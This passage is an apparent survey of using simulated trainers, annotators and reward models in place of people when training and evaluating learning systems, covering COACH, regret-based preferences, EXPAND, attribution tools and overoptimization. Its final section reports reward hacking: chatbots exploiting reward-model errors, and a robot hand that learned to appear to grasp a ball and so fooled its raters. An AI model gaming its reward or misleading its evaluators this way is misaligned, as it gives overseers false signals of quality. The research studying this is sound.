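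Each worker saw three episodes. In the first two, the dog's behavior was bad, alright or good, depending on the worker's group. In the last, it was "alright" for every group, meaning the dog avoided the green squares but took a detour. If feedback depends only on the action, all three groups should have responded the same way to the first step of the last episode.

| Dog's earlier behavior | Average feedback | Median feedback | Advantage model predicts |
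| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | Positive |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | Zero |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | Negative |

Workers tended to praise the step if the dog had been worse before, and to criticize it otherwise. This is strong evidence against any response model that ignores the learner's history, including those of TAMER and policy shaping. It is weaker evidence for the advantage model. A dog that behaves as it always has gets an advantage of zero, but workers criticized it, and they were no harsher on the dog that had got worse. Perhaps they criticized the detour as a wrong choice unless the dog had recently done something worse. A simulated trainer that gives exact advantages would not reproduce this pattern.

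The researchers also tried COACH on a real wheeled robot and taught it five behaviors, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed at the two that required combining skills. TAMER also tended to forget what it had learned. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5 and TAMER predicts feedback of 4 for staying still and 3 for moving forward. If the trainer then rewards staying with a single +1, the prediction for staying falls to 2.5, and the robot moves forward. The researchers produced this effect on the real robot, which drove off after they rewarded it for staying.

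A person did all of this training, but that person was a co-author of the paper. They praised improvements more strongly and gave less praise as the robot learned, the habits COACH was designed to exploit. A human trainer who knows the method can still share its assumptions. A fairer comparison would have used trainers who didn't know which algorithm was running.

### Comparing clips by total reward or by regret

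The same ambiguity affects comparisons between clips. The oracle in the previous section adds up the reward in each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how well the learner played its situation instead. Their measure is *regret*, the reward that a clip threw away compared with perfect play:

regret = V*(start) − [summed reward + V*(end)]

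V* is the most reward a player could still collect from a given situation. This version of the formula applies when actions have predictable results. A clip of perfect play has zero regret, however bad the situation was.

An example adapted from the paper has two clips of a car near a brick wall. In clip 1, the car is about to crash but escapes with a scrape. In clip 2, the car is safe at first and then speeds toward the wall, but the clip ends before it hits anything.

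| Clip | Summed reward | V* at start | V* at end | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −2 | −5 | −3 | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −3 | −5 | −3 − (0 − 5) = 2 |

Both response models use the Bradley-Terry formula, one with summed reward and the other with regret. Summed reward gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e²), or 0.12, of preferring clip 1. Regret, where lower is better, gives 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. An oracle following the summed-reward rule and a person following the regret rule would choose the same clip only 21% of the time.

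The two rules give the same probabilities if both clips start in the same place and run to the end of the task, and actions have predictable results. A researcher who compared only complete attempts would therefore never notice the difference, while one who compared short clips from the middle might see it constantly. In chess, for example, the reward comes only at the end, so the summed-reward rule scores a clip of brilliant middle-game play the same as a clip of blunders.

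Knox and colleagues collected comparisons from online workers in a simulated delivery task. The delivery agent moves over a grid and loses one or two points per step, depending on the road surface. It earns 50 points for reaching the destination and loses 50 for running into a sheep. The regret rule predicted the workers' choices better than the summed-reward rule did, and it produced reward functions that led to behavior that better matched people's interests.

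This world was small and had simple rules, so a worker could probably see the best move. The regret rule depends on that ability, as Knox and colleagues acknowledge. The crowd workers who watched a two-legged walker thrash about in the study by Metcalf and colleagues seem less likely to have had it, since few people know the best way to get such a body off the floor.

The rules also differ in how they treat luck. A person who judges by results might prefer a clip in which someone buys a lottery ticket and wins, while one who judges by decisions would not. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, and that training or interface design can influence which they choose.

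### How far a wrong response model distorts the reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people answer by regret but the learner assumes they answer by summed reward. Part of the answer follows from the definitions. The regret of a clip is minus the sum of its moves' advantages, measured against perfect play. A learner that fits summed reward can therefore match these answers exactly by using each move's advantage as its "reward". The best move in any situation then earns zero and every other move earns less, so a learner that maximizes this false reward still behaves perfectly, despite its wrong assumption about how people answer.

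That good fortune depends on a constant that can't be determined from the answers, because adding the same number to the reward of every step doesn't change the comparison between two equally long clips. The constant matters a lot in a task that ends at a goal. Suppose every step has a reward of -1, so stepping away from the goal and back has a regret of 2, or 1 per step. If the fit happens to add more than 1 to every step, wandering forever earns more than finishing.

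The summed-reward model has this problem even when it is correct. Knox and colleagues prove that a simulated trainer following the summed-reward rule can give infinitely many answers without revealing which behavior is best. A reward of −1 per step sends the learner to the goal and a reward of +1 per step keeps it away, but both produce the same comparisons between clips of equal length. In their experiments, the summed-reward learner did extremely badly in such tasks unless they added a workaround. This failure on a same-model test is useful, like the one in Wirgin's mirror example. They also prove that with regret, unlimited answers always identify a reward function with the right best behavior.

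Small errors in the response model can also have large effects. In another example from Knox and colleagues, a safe option is worth 0 and a gamble has equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. The gamble is the better choice if the win is worth 11, and the safe option is better if the win is worth 9. Suppose a person compares a clip of the win with a clip of the safe option, following the summed-reward rule with Bradley-Terry noise. They choose the safe clip about 2 times in 100,000 if the win is worth 11, and about 12 times in 100,000 if it is worth 9. The learner has to infer whether to gamble from this difference of one answer in 10,000, and nobody knows the error rate of a real crowd that precisely.

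Theorists have studied the general problem, mostly for learners that infer a reward from what people do. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), Hong, Bhatia and Dragan prove that a small, carefully chosen bias in behavior can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. They also give conditions under which this error grows only in proportion to the error in the response model. Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic, concluding in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that very mild mistakes in the model can produce very large errors. The two papers disagree mainly about which mistakes to expect from people, and a simulated trainer can't settle that question.

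Another option is to influence people to answer as the model predicts. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues showed people the quantities behind a response model, trained them to follow it, or reworded the question. All three had a significant effect. If this works in practice, a simulated trainer that follows the model becomes more representative of real people, but only those who have had the same training.

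### Artificial trainers beside human ones

A few studies have put artificial and human trainers in the same role. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment*, Moreira, Rivas and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated robot arm to sort six objects by color and shape. An adviser chose 100 of the arm's early actions, and the arm then learned by itself for 300 episodes. In one condition, the adviser was an earlier copy of the learner, with the same network and training method. In another, eleven people aged 16 to 24 advised the arm.

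The arm collected a total reward of 370 without advice, 607 with the artificial adviser and 590 with the human advisers. The difference between the two kinds of adviser was not significant (p = 0.40), but that p-value fits a test on the average rewards in each of the 300 episodes, which doesn't measure how much human advisers differ from one another. They differed quite a lot, with totals of 561, 604 and 630 for three of them. The artificial adviser's total falls within that range, so the study gives no sign that it misrepresents people.

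This set-up was unlikely to show a difference between the advisers, because resembling the learner matters little when both advisers know the right action and can say it directly. The advisers named actions and didn't evaluate them, so the learner had no praise to misread. The researchers had also explained the solution to the human advisers, and sorting an object takes just three moves: grab it, move to the correct table and drop it.

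In a small version of Pac-Man, a learner scored higher with human trainers than with an artificial one when both gave their advice early. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, built the artificial trainer, an oracle, by training a policy with Q-learning until it played optimally. The oracle marked the move its policy would choose as right and all others as wrong. Ten volunteers each trained the learner five times, taking up to an hour and a half per run.

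When Yu and colleagues looked into the reason, they found that the oracle accepted only one way to win and criticized any other the learner found. The volunteers accepted several good strategies, and sometimes sent Pac-Man toward the ghost to reach food sooner. The researchers came up with this explanation after seeing the result and didn't test it with an oracle that accepts every winning move. But it is plausible, and they note that an earlier study saw the same effect. It also shows that "optimal" feedback isn't necessarily the most useful.

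The same study also tested how much the simulated trainer's error rate matters, using a game in which a cart balances a pole. It compared four ways of using advice. Two steer the learner's choice of action directly, and the others change its rewards or its estimates of future reward. When the simulated advice was right half the time, the methods that steer actions did far worse than the others, and one never settled on a solution. When the advice was right 80% of the time but covered only 1% of steps, all four did about equally well and beat learning alone. With advice from real people, the four methods were again about equal, but only slightly better than learning alone. A researcher who guessed the wrong error rate would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which method to use.

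Choosing the simulated trainer by its score can also be a mistake. Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, trained 100 agents to clean a table, a task with a short solution and a long one. The agents that nearly always used the short route earned the most reward. Others had practiced both routes about equally and earned less, but they made better teachers because they could give good advice wherever the learner was. The specialists, much like the Pac-Man oracle, had hardly any experience off their own route. Using the highest-scoring agent as the simulated trainer, which is the usual practice, may therefore make a method look worse than it would with a knowledgeable person.

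In other studies, the simulated trainer suits the learner especially well. Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces*, studied D-COACH, which is unrelated to the COACH described above despite its name. In D-COACH, the trainer tells the learner which way to correct an action, such as steering further left. Their simulated trainer was a policy that a person had taught with D-COACH. It compared its own action with the learner's and sent the direction of the difference, which is exactly the signal that D-COACH needs.

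The researchers used this trainer to test which parts of an improved D-COACH mattered. In a car-racing game, removing one component cut the score after 20 minutes by more than half. They then asked ten people to teach the full method and the older version. The full method cut teaching time by about 45% in one driving task and more than 80% in another, mostly because it skipped a session in which people recorded demonstrations for the older version. After that session, the two learned at almost the same speed. The human test supports the new method as a whole, but it didn't include the stripped-down versions, so the ranking of the components depends on a trainer that D-COACH had produced.

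Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, tested a learner that depends even more on its theory of the trainer, and they did check the theory with people. In their set-up, a teacher sees a small batch of examples and picks the most helpful one. An ordinary learner adjusts itself to fit that example. The teacher-aware learner also asks why the teacher passed over the others. If g is the adjustment that the chosen example calls for and ḡ is the average adjustment over the batch, weighted by how likely the teacher was to pick each example, the learner changes its parameters by

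−η g − 2βη² (g − ḡ)

where η is the learning rate and β expresses how carefully it thinks the teacher chooses. With β = 0, the second part disappears and the learner becomes an ordinary one.

The machine teacher picked examples with almost the same formula that the teacher-aware learner used to interpret them, and that learner did far better than the other on every task. By itself, this result would be weak evidence about how the learners would do with human teachers. Yuan and colleagues then asked 20 university students to teach both learners the rewards on five small maps. At each step, a student saw ten arrows and chose the one that would help most. The teacher-aware learner again did better on every measure (p < 0.01), but the gains were smaller than with the machine teacher.

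When the researchers replaced the students with a teacher that chose at random, the advantage disappeared and the results became more erratic. The second part of the rule also makes the learner take bigger steps, which might have helped regardless of who was teaching. The results with the random teacher make that explanation unlikely, so the students' choices must have carried some of the information the learner was designed to use. The results with the machine teacher overstated the benefit but correctly showed which learner would do better.

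In these comparisons, simulated trainers both overstated and understated how well the learner would do with people. The machine teacher chose examples the way the learner assumed a teacher would, and the benefit shrank when people chose them instead. The Pac-Man oracle rejected good moves that people would have accepted, so it understated what the learner could do with a human trainer. A poor result with a simulated trainer is therefore not a safe reason to abandon a method, especially if the trainer accepts only one solution or follows a rule that suits a rival method.

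## Trained networks and attribution tools in place of human explanations

A trainer who only marks an action as bad leaves the learner to guess the reason. Someone teaching a car to brake could also point at the stop sign. This helps because training data usually fits several rules, and pointing at the sign excludes some of them. Giving such explanations also makes a person harder to simulate, since the simulating program has to mark what matters as well as judge the behavior.

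Teso and Kersting proposed a form of this called explanatory interactive learning. According to *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020), a model explains its prediction and a person corrects the explanation by marking a feature as irrelevant. *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023) describes the next step, in which the program creates extra training examples that differ from the original only in that feature. For example, if a person marks the postcode on a loan application as irrelevant, the learner sees copies with other postcodes and the same decision, so it learns to ignore postcodes.

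### How EXPAND uses marks on an image

*Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) applied a similar idea to agents that learn from images. In its method, EXPAND, a trainer watches a recording of the learner's play, labels actions as good or bad, and draws boxes around the parts of the image that matter. The learner is a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the future reward Q(s, a) of each action. It learns from both the trainer's feedback and the game's own reward.

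The labels enter through the *advantage loss*, which penalizes the learner when its ranking of actions conflicts with the trainer's label:

good label: loss = max Q(s, ·) − Q(s, a)

bad label, if a is the learner's top choice: loss = Q(s, a) − [Q(s, b) − 0.05]

Here b is the next-best action. Suppose the learner values accelerating at 4.2 and braking at 4.0. A "good" label on braking gives a loss of 0.2, and a "bad" label on accelerating gives a loss of 0.25. In both cases training continues until braking has the highest value. Unlike COACH, EXPAND assumes that a label doesn't depend on how well the learner currently plays.

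The boxes enter through blurring. EXPAND makes five copies of each labelled image and blurs everything outside the boxes by a different amount in each. It applies the advantage loss to the copies as well as the original, and adds an *invariance loss*:

invariance loss = average of |Q(s, a) − Q(blurred s, a)| over all actions and copies

If blurring the background changes the value of braking from 4.0 to 3.4, the learner must have been using something in the background. The invariance loss pushes the two values together. The total feedback loss is the advantage loss plus 0.1 times the invariance loss.

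This works only if the boxes contain everything relevant. If a trainer forgets to mark a pedestrian, EXPAND blurs the pedestrian and trains the learner to act as if nobody were there.

### Labels from networks and boxes from hand-written rules

In the simulated tests, trained networks supplied the good and bad labels. For four Atari games, Guan and colleagues used networks from Atari Zoo, a collection of trained game-playing models. For Pixel-Taxi, a small grid world in which a taxi must deliver the right passenger, they used a trained DQN, so one DQN was teaching another. Such a teacher only recommends behavior that a DQN can learn from images of the game, whereas a human trainer might base advice on something the learner can't represent.

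This resemblance probably did little to inflate the main comparison. The final score was the game's reward, so a mistake that teacher and learner shared would lower it. The closest baseline, DQN-Feedback, learned from the same labels without the boxes, so labels that were easy to learn would have helped both methods.

Hand-written programs drew the boxes, marking the taxi, the passenger and the destination in Pixel-Taxi, and the ball and both paddles in Pong. These programs encode what the researchers knew about each game, so they avoid the circularity of using a network similar to the learner. But they follow the same rule in every image, so the simulated tests don't show how much a trainer's forgetfulness would hurt learning.

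| Task | Result with simulated feedback (five runs) | Human test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel-Taxi | Near-optimal play with about 35% fewer samples | None |
| Pong | Near-optimal play with about 35% fewer samples | None |
| Asterix | Clearly higher score than both feedback baselines | None |
| Enduro, first 1,000 steps | Score of 60 after 80,000 samples, against 120,000 for a deep version of TAMER | EXPAND beat DQN-Feedback |
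| Montezuma's Revenge, first room | About equal to DQN-Feedback | None |

Three graduate students served as trainers in the human test. The researchers ran each method three times, with at most 30 minutes of interaction per run. Trainers gave 2,405 labels on average with DQN-Feedback and 2,026 labels with boxes with EXPAND. EXPAND's learner played clearly better, so in this game the boxes more than made up for the 16% reduction in labels.

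An object detector drew boxes around the lanes and cars and tracked them, so the students mainly had to deselect the irrelevant ones, although they could also add boxes. Their marks therefore started from much the same objects that the hand-written program used. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it leaves open how EXPAND would perform with marks that people draw from scratch, or in games where no detector works well.

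The human test also had only one baseline. With simulated feedback, Guan and colleagues had compared EXPAND with two other ways of using the boxes. One trained a separate network to predict the boxes in new images, which helped only in Pong. The other trained the learner's own attention map to match the boxes and failed on all five tasks. Whether people's boxes would produce the same ranking is unknown.

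### Annotators who disagree with the correct answer

A study of medical scans measured what a simulation misses when it always marks the right place. Outlining the tumors in a whole-body PET scan can take more than an hour, so researchers have built interactive tools. An annotator clicks on a lesion or healthy tissue, the model redraws its outline, and the annotator clicks again to correct it. Developers often test these tools with a "robot user", a program that compares the model's outline with the correct one and clicks on an error.

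*Rethinking Annotator Simulation* (Marinov, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared four such programs with real annotators who had a medical background. The programs' clicks always agreed with the correct labels, while 25% of the annotators' clicks fell outside them. Some of these landed just beyond a blurry edge, and others on bright regions that the labels left out.

The researchers measured the model's accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between two outlines divided by their combined size. Scores with the older robot users differed from those with real annotators by an average of 8.7 to 11.6 percentage points, and the simulated scores were too high.

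Marinov and colleagues then built a robot user that makes both kinds of off-label click. Each click has a 13.4% chance of being shifted at random and the same chance of being placed on a bright region outside the label, so about 25% of clicks involve at least one of these errors. The robot user cut the average difference in Dice score to 3.6 points. Random shifts alone left a difference of 6.0 points and bright-region clicks alone left 6.9, so imitating both kinds of error worked better than matching the error rate alone.

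They had chosen these settings to fit the first group of annotators, so a good match with that group was expected. A second study with four new annotators and six scans is better evidence. The difference was 3.7 points with the new robot user and at least 7.0 with the older robot users.

The older robot users were inaccurate, and testing with them was also circular. The same labels determined both where they clicked and how the model scored, so every click steered the model toward the answer the researchers would grade it against. A real annotator who clicks on a bright spot outside the label may lower the score even if the spot is a tumor. The lower human scores therefore don't prove that the annotators produced worse outlines. The new robot user doesn't solve this problem, because its score still depends on the same labels.

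### When an attribution tool supplies the marks

Hand-written rules work only if someone can program what matters. For ordinary photographs or text, a researcher might instead take the marks from an attribution tool. One such tool, LIME, changes parts of the input and fits a simple model to the effect on the output. SHAP averages a feature's effect over many combinations of other features. Integrated gradients adds up how sensitive the output is to each feature as the input changes from a blank one to the real one.

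All of these tools measure what a network uses, whereas a person marks what it should use. Suppose nearly every boat in a set of photographs is on water, and a network has learned to recognize boats by the water. An attribution tool will correctly mark the water. A similar network will easily learn to match these marks, because its inductive bias already favors the water. EXPAND would make matters worse by keeping the water sharp and blurring the boat.

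Suppose 90 of 100 test photographs show either a boat on water or neither a boat nor water, and the other ten show a boat on land or water without a boat. A learner trained on the tool's marks agrees with the first network on all 100 photographs and with people on 90. A learner trained on people's marks agrees with people on all 100 and with the first network on 90. If the first network also grades the test, the tool's marks appear better than the human ones.

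The choice of marks could also change how methods rank. Matching the learner's attention map to the boxes failed in the EXPAND experiments, but matching it to a map from a similar network would probably be easier. A simulated test that used such maps could therefore favor the method that did worst with hand-written marks.

It is hard to find studies that give a learner an attribution tool's output as if a person had marked it, and then repeat the test with people. But several studies have measured how much the tools agree with people and with one another. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) compared the 10% of words that each of seven tools ranked highest in film reviews. Integrated gradients and LIME shared 16% of these words, when random choice would give 10%. The two most similar tools shared 49%. The words a simulated annotator marks would therefore depend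 heavily on which tool the researcher picked.

*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compares attributions with human marks on two tasks that involve relating one text to another. Single words chosen by SHAP-style values, attention or integrated gradients often matched the human marks less well than random words. Pairs of phrases matched them better, perhaps partly because the human marks in these datasets also link parts of the two texts.

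Removing the marked phrase pairs, however, changed the model's answer less often than removing marked single words, so the marks that looked more human captured less of what the model was using. Researchers therefore can't assume that a more accurate attribution tool will better simulate a human annotator.

### Marks from a vision-language model, and from a few people

Vision-language models, which process both images and text, are a more promising source of marks because they can take the task into account. *AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) used one to help train a driving program from recordings of an expert. The model inferred the task from sampled frames, a detector found and tracked the objects, and the model then selected the ones that mattered for the expert's action. Training penalized the driving program for responding to anything else.

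| Method | Driving score on familiar routes | Driving score on new routes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation without marks | 47.8 | 12.2 |
| Marks from the vision-language model | 62.4 | 30.2 |

The best methods that used recordings of human gaze scored about two points lower than the vision-language model on each set of routes. This difference is less than one standard error, so the model's marks appear to have done about as well as gaze. Circularity can't explain the result, because a driving simulator computed the scores without using the vision-language model.

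The study doesn't measure how much the model's marks overlap with gaze, and the methods also used their marks differently. Gong and colleagues spread each mark over several frames, so an object stayed marked when the detector briefly missed it. Without this step, their score on familiar routes fell to 49.8, about ten points below the best gaze method. How the marks were processed therefore mattered at least as much as where they came from.

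Researchers can also have people mark what matters in a few images and train a network to predict the marks for the rest. *ViSaRL* (Liang, Thomason and Bıyık, 2024) did this for robot tasks such as opening a drawer or a door. Adding the marks as an input raised the average success rate from 46% to 58% with one type of image encoder and from 48% to 65% with another. The predictor can still make mistakes, but it learns from people, not from the network that the marks are meant to guide.

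### A model as the reader of explanations

Simulation can also replace the person who reads an explanation and tries to understand a model. A common test of an explanation is whether it helps the reader predict the model's answers. Pruthi and colleagues automated this test by training a student network to imitate a teacher network, with and without explanations of the teacher's answers. They then removed the explanations and counted how often the two networks agreed on new examples.

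Removing the explanations at test time matters because an explanation can give away the answer. A tool could highlight the first word whenever the answer is "negative" and the second whenever it is "positive". The student could then score perfectly without understanding anything.

Pruthi and colleagues also describe an extreme case of circularity. An explanation that listed all the teacher's weights would let an identical student copy them and score perfectly, but it would be useless to a person. They ruled this out by limiting explanations to highlighted text and trying students with different architectures. The ranking of the tools was fairly stable across these students, with attention and integrated gradients near the top and LIME near the bottom. However, all the students were still neural networks, so they could share a bias that people lack.

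Sun and colleagues cite work by Pruthi's team as evidence that automated tests correlate strongly with human studies, although that work concentrated on tests that need no human participants. Assuming such a correlation is especially risky in Sun and colleagues' experiment, because every student had the same architecture as the model it was trying to predict. Phrase pairs helped these students most in nine of twelve comparisons. Phrase pairs also matched human marks better, which offers some independent support for this result, but Sun and colleagues didn't test whether phrase pairs help human readers.

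*Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso et al., 2022) optimized explanations for a student network by repeatedly training the student and then adjusting the explanations to reduce its errors. The resulting explanations were closer to human ones than those from standard tools, both in comparisons with human marks on text and in a user study with images. One likely reason is that the method could only choose how much weight to give each of the model's existing attention patterns. This left little room for a code that only a network can use, which optimizing for a student network otherwise seems even more likely to produce.

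Language models can now read explanations without special training. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) used GPT-5-mini to predict how three smaller models would answer questions about a passage. Showing it which sentence had most influenced an earlier answer raised its exact-match accuracy by 10 to 17 points, while showing it the most influential word made almost no difference.

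Hong and Roth then trained a student network on the same kinds of explanation. For attributions, gains in the two tests were weakly or even negatively correlated, so the two simulated readers can't both be good guides to which attributions help people. The study had no human readers, and Hong and Roth say it is an open question how well the tests match human understanding.

### Simulations designed around a human study

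In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) took a more modest approach, which they call SimEvals. They trained a network on exactly the information that participants in a planned study would see, to find out whether it contained the answer, not to predict how well people would do. If a trained network can't answer from an explanation, a person probably can't either.

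Chen and colleagues compared the network with people on three tasks. The first was to predict a model's output, the second to say whether the output would rise if one feature increased, and the third to say whether the model's training data contained a certain error. The human results for the first task came from an earlier study by Hase and Bansal. For the other two, Chen and colleagues recruited 20 online workers per type of explanation. GAM, in the table below, is a type of model that shows each feature's contribution directly.

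| Task | Explanation | Network's accuracy | People's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predict the output | LIME | 100% | 82% |
| | Anchors (if-then rules) | 94% | 76% |
| | None | 89% | 71% |
| Predict the effect of a change | LIME | 100% | 69% |
| | SHAP | 65% | 41% |
| | GAM | 64% | 46% |
| | None | 60% | 49% |
| Find the data error | SHAP | 100% | 67% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64% |
| | LIME | 76% | 48% |
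| | None | 67% | 41% |

The network was far more accurate than people in every row. Large differences between its scores still went in the same direction as the differences between people's scores, but small ones didn't always. On the second task, the network did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse. Neither difference is reliable, and Chen and colleagues advise researchers to act only on large ones.

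LIME succeeded here but ranked low with Pruthi's students. These results are compatible because the tasks were different and readers in these studies kept the explanation while answering. Together, the results show that a simulated reader needs to be given the same task as the person it replaces.

*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) went further by giving the simulated reader human limits. The reader was a decision tree with at most two questions in a row, and its input numbers were rounded to one significant figure. One version used only the two largest weights in an explanation, to imitate a person in a hurry.

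The simulation produced 17 predictions about which explanations would work better. One was that people would need explanations faithful to every detail to catch a model using a forbidden feature. The researchers tested these predictions on 156 people, with about ten in each group. Seven held for all participants and 13 held for the better-scoring half. No result went the other way, but the small groups and one-sided statistical tests would have made a reversal hard to establish.

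Part of this agreement comes from the design. Nofshin and colleagues chose conditions in which the simulation showed clear differences and deliberately included questions that the simulated reader got right with the best explanation and wrong with others. This is a reasonable way to find an effect with few participants, but it makes the simulation look more accurate than it would on questions chosen at random. The figure of 13 also applies only to people who had done well, many of whom had worked out how to use the explanation.

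The simulation was least accurate for people under time pressure. None of its five predictions for that condition held across all participants, so using only the two largest weights was a poor way to simulate time pressure. On the forbidden-feature task, people did better than the simulated reader. They realized that any nonzero weight meant the model had used the feature, while the simulated reader, a decision tree, had learned a higher cutoff and missed the small weights.

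## Reward models and language models as stand-ins for human raters in language-model training

When researchers train a chatbot on human preferences, people can't rate every answer it writes. A reward model fitted to people's earlier comparisons does most of the rating, and the chatbot can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model scores long answers slightly too high, the answers grow longer and their scores rise, but at some point people start to like them less. Researchers call this *overoptimization*.

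A simulator for this kind of training should reproduce overoptimization. If simulated ratings keep rising where human ratings would fall, a team that relies on the simulator will train too long and may pick the wrong method.

### A large reward model in place of people

Tracing the rise and fall of quality with human raters would take an enormous number of labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a reward model play the part of the people instead:

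1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had built for its InstructGPT chatbot work, and treated its scores as the truth. This is the *gold reward model*.
2. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which the team kept 10,000 for testing.
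3. Smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from the comparisons.
4. The team optimized a learner against a proxy and tracked both the proxy's score and the gold score.

They optimized with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, and with reinforcement learning, which changes the learner itself.

The team measured how far optimization had gone by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized learner and the original one. Each answer from the optimized learner has a probability under that learner and a probability under the original. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, and the distance d is the square root of the divergence. For best-of-n, the team used the formula KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 1.4 for the best of 16, 2.4 for the best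 of 1,000 and 3.2 for the best of 60,000.

With the gold score set to zero at the start, these curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much optimization helps at first, and β how quickly the benefit wears off. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, or roughly the best of 150 answers. The gold score falls back to zero at d = 4, but reaching that distance would take about 24 million answers per prompt. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the original learner, so it can do more damage.

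Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons led to less overoptimization. The learner's size hardly mattered, as learners with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance.

Proxy errors that are normally distributed and independent of quality, as in the formula in the first section, also cannot explain the fall in the gold score. With such errors, harder optimization would bring smaller gains but never a loss. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that the proxy becomes unreliable on answers unlike those it learned from. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy would keep rewarding length after it had stopped helping.

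### What the gold model shares with its proxies

The gold model, the proxies and the learner all started from pretrained GPT-3 models, and the gold model and the proxies have the same architecture apart from size. If pretraining leads both to score some kind of bad answer too highly, the learner can produce such answers without lowering its gold score. This shared error should make overoptimization look milder, or start later, than it would with human raters. Gao and colleagues list the correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not transfer to real settings.

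The labels are also less noisy than human ones. The gold model always labels the same comparison the same way, and even the smallest difference in score determines the label. Human raters misread answers, lose concentration and disagree about what a good answer is. Gao and colleagues tried drawing labels at random according to the gold model's confidence, but went back to fixed labels because the random ones made the results noisier.

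This design can't detect a more serious human error, which is that people sometimes choose an answer that only looks good. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. If raters were fooled in similar ways when they labelled the gold model's training data, the gold model may have learned to reward such answers, and the experiment then counts them as good. Gao and colleagues call this gap between labels and what people really want the main limitation of their work. Their curves show how a weaker model diverges from the stronger one it imitates, but they don't measure how much optimization human raters would tolerate.

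### Reward-model ensembles

One possible remedy for overoptimization is to combine several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and tried three rules for combining their scores:

- Take the average.
- Take the lowest score (the worst-case rule).
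- Take the average minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the penalty for disagreement.

Suppose all five proxies give answer A a score of 2, while one gives answer B a 6 and the other four give it a 1. Both answers average 2. A beats B by 2 to 1 under the worst-case rule and by 2 to 0 under the variance rule with λ = 0.5. But if all five wrongly give answer C a 6, C wins under every rule.

The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human comparisons, and the proxies came from a different family of pretrained models, so gold and proxy had less in common than in the original design. Coste and colleagues also tested a version with 25% of the labels flipped, to imitate disagreement between people. With best-of-n, the worst-case and variance rules showed no overoptimization in either version, but averaging did when the labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, the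 worst-case and variance rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original learner to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which lowered performance considerably.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, using human preference data. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of text. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each language model, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. These were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points.

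When one reward model picked the best of n answers and the others scored its choice, reward models from the same pretraining run gave it higher scores than those from other runs. All the reward models for a task had learned from the same human labels, so this gap isolates the errors that come from sharing a pretraining run. A gold model that shares the proxy's pretraining can therefore be too lenient even if it has never seen the proxy's labels. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that an earlier experiment by Bai and others may have understated overoptimization in this way. That experiment used separate human comparisons to fit one reward model for training and another for measurement, but both had the same pretraining data.

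The choice of grader changed the results too. Eisenstein and colleagues graded the trained learners first with a larger reward model fitted to the same human preferences as the proxies, then with PaLM 2, a general language model that hadn't seen those preferences. Under PaLM 2's grades, more of the learners got worse as reinforcement learning moved them further from where they started, so the first grader's scores had understated the overoptimization. Even the PaLM 2 test may have been lenient, because PaLM 2 isn't a human rater and the learner in the dialogue task was a small PaLM 2 model.

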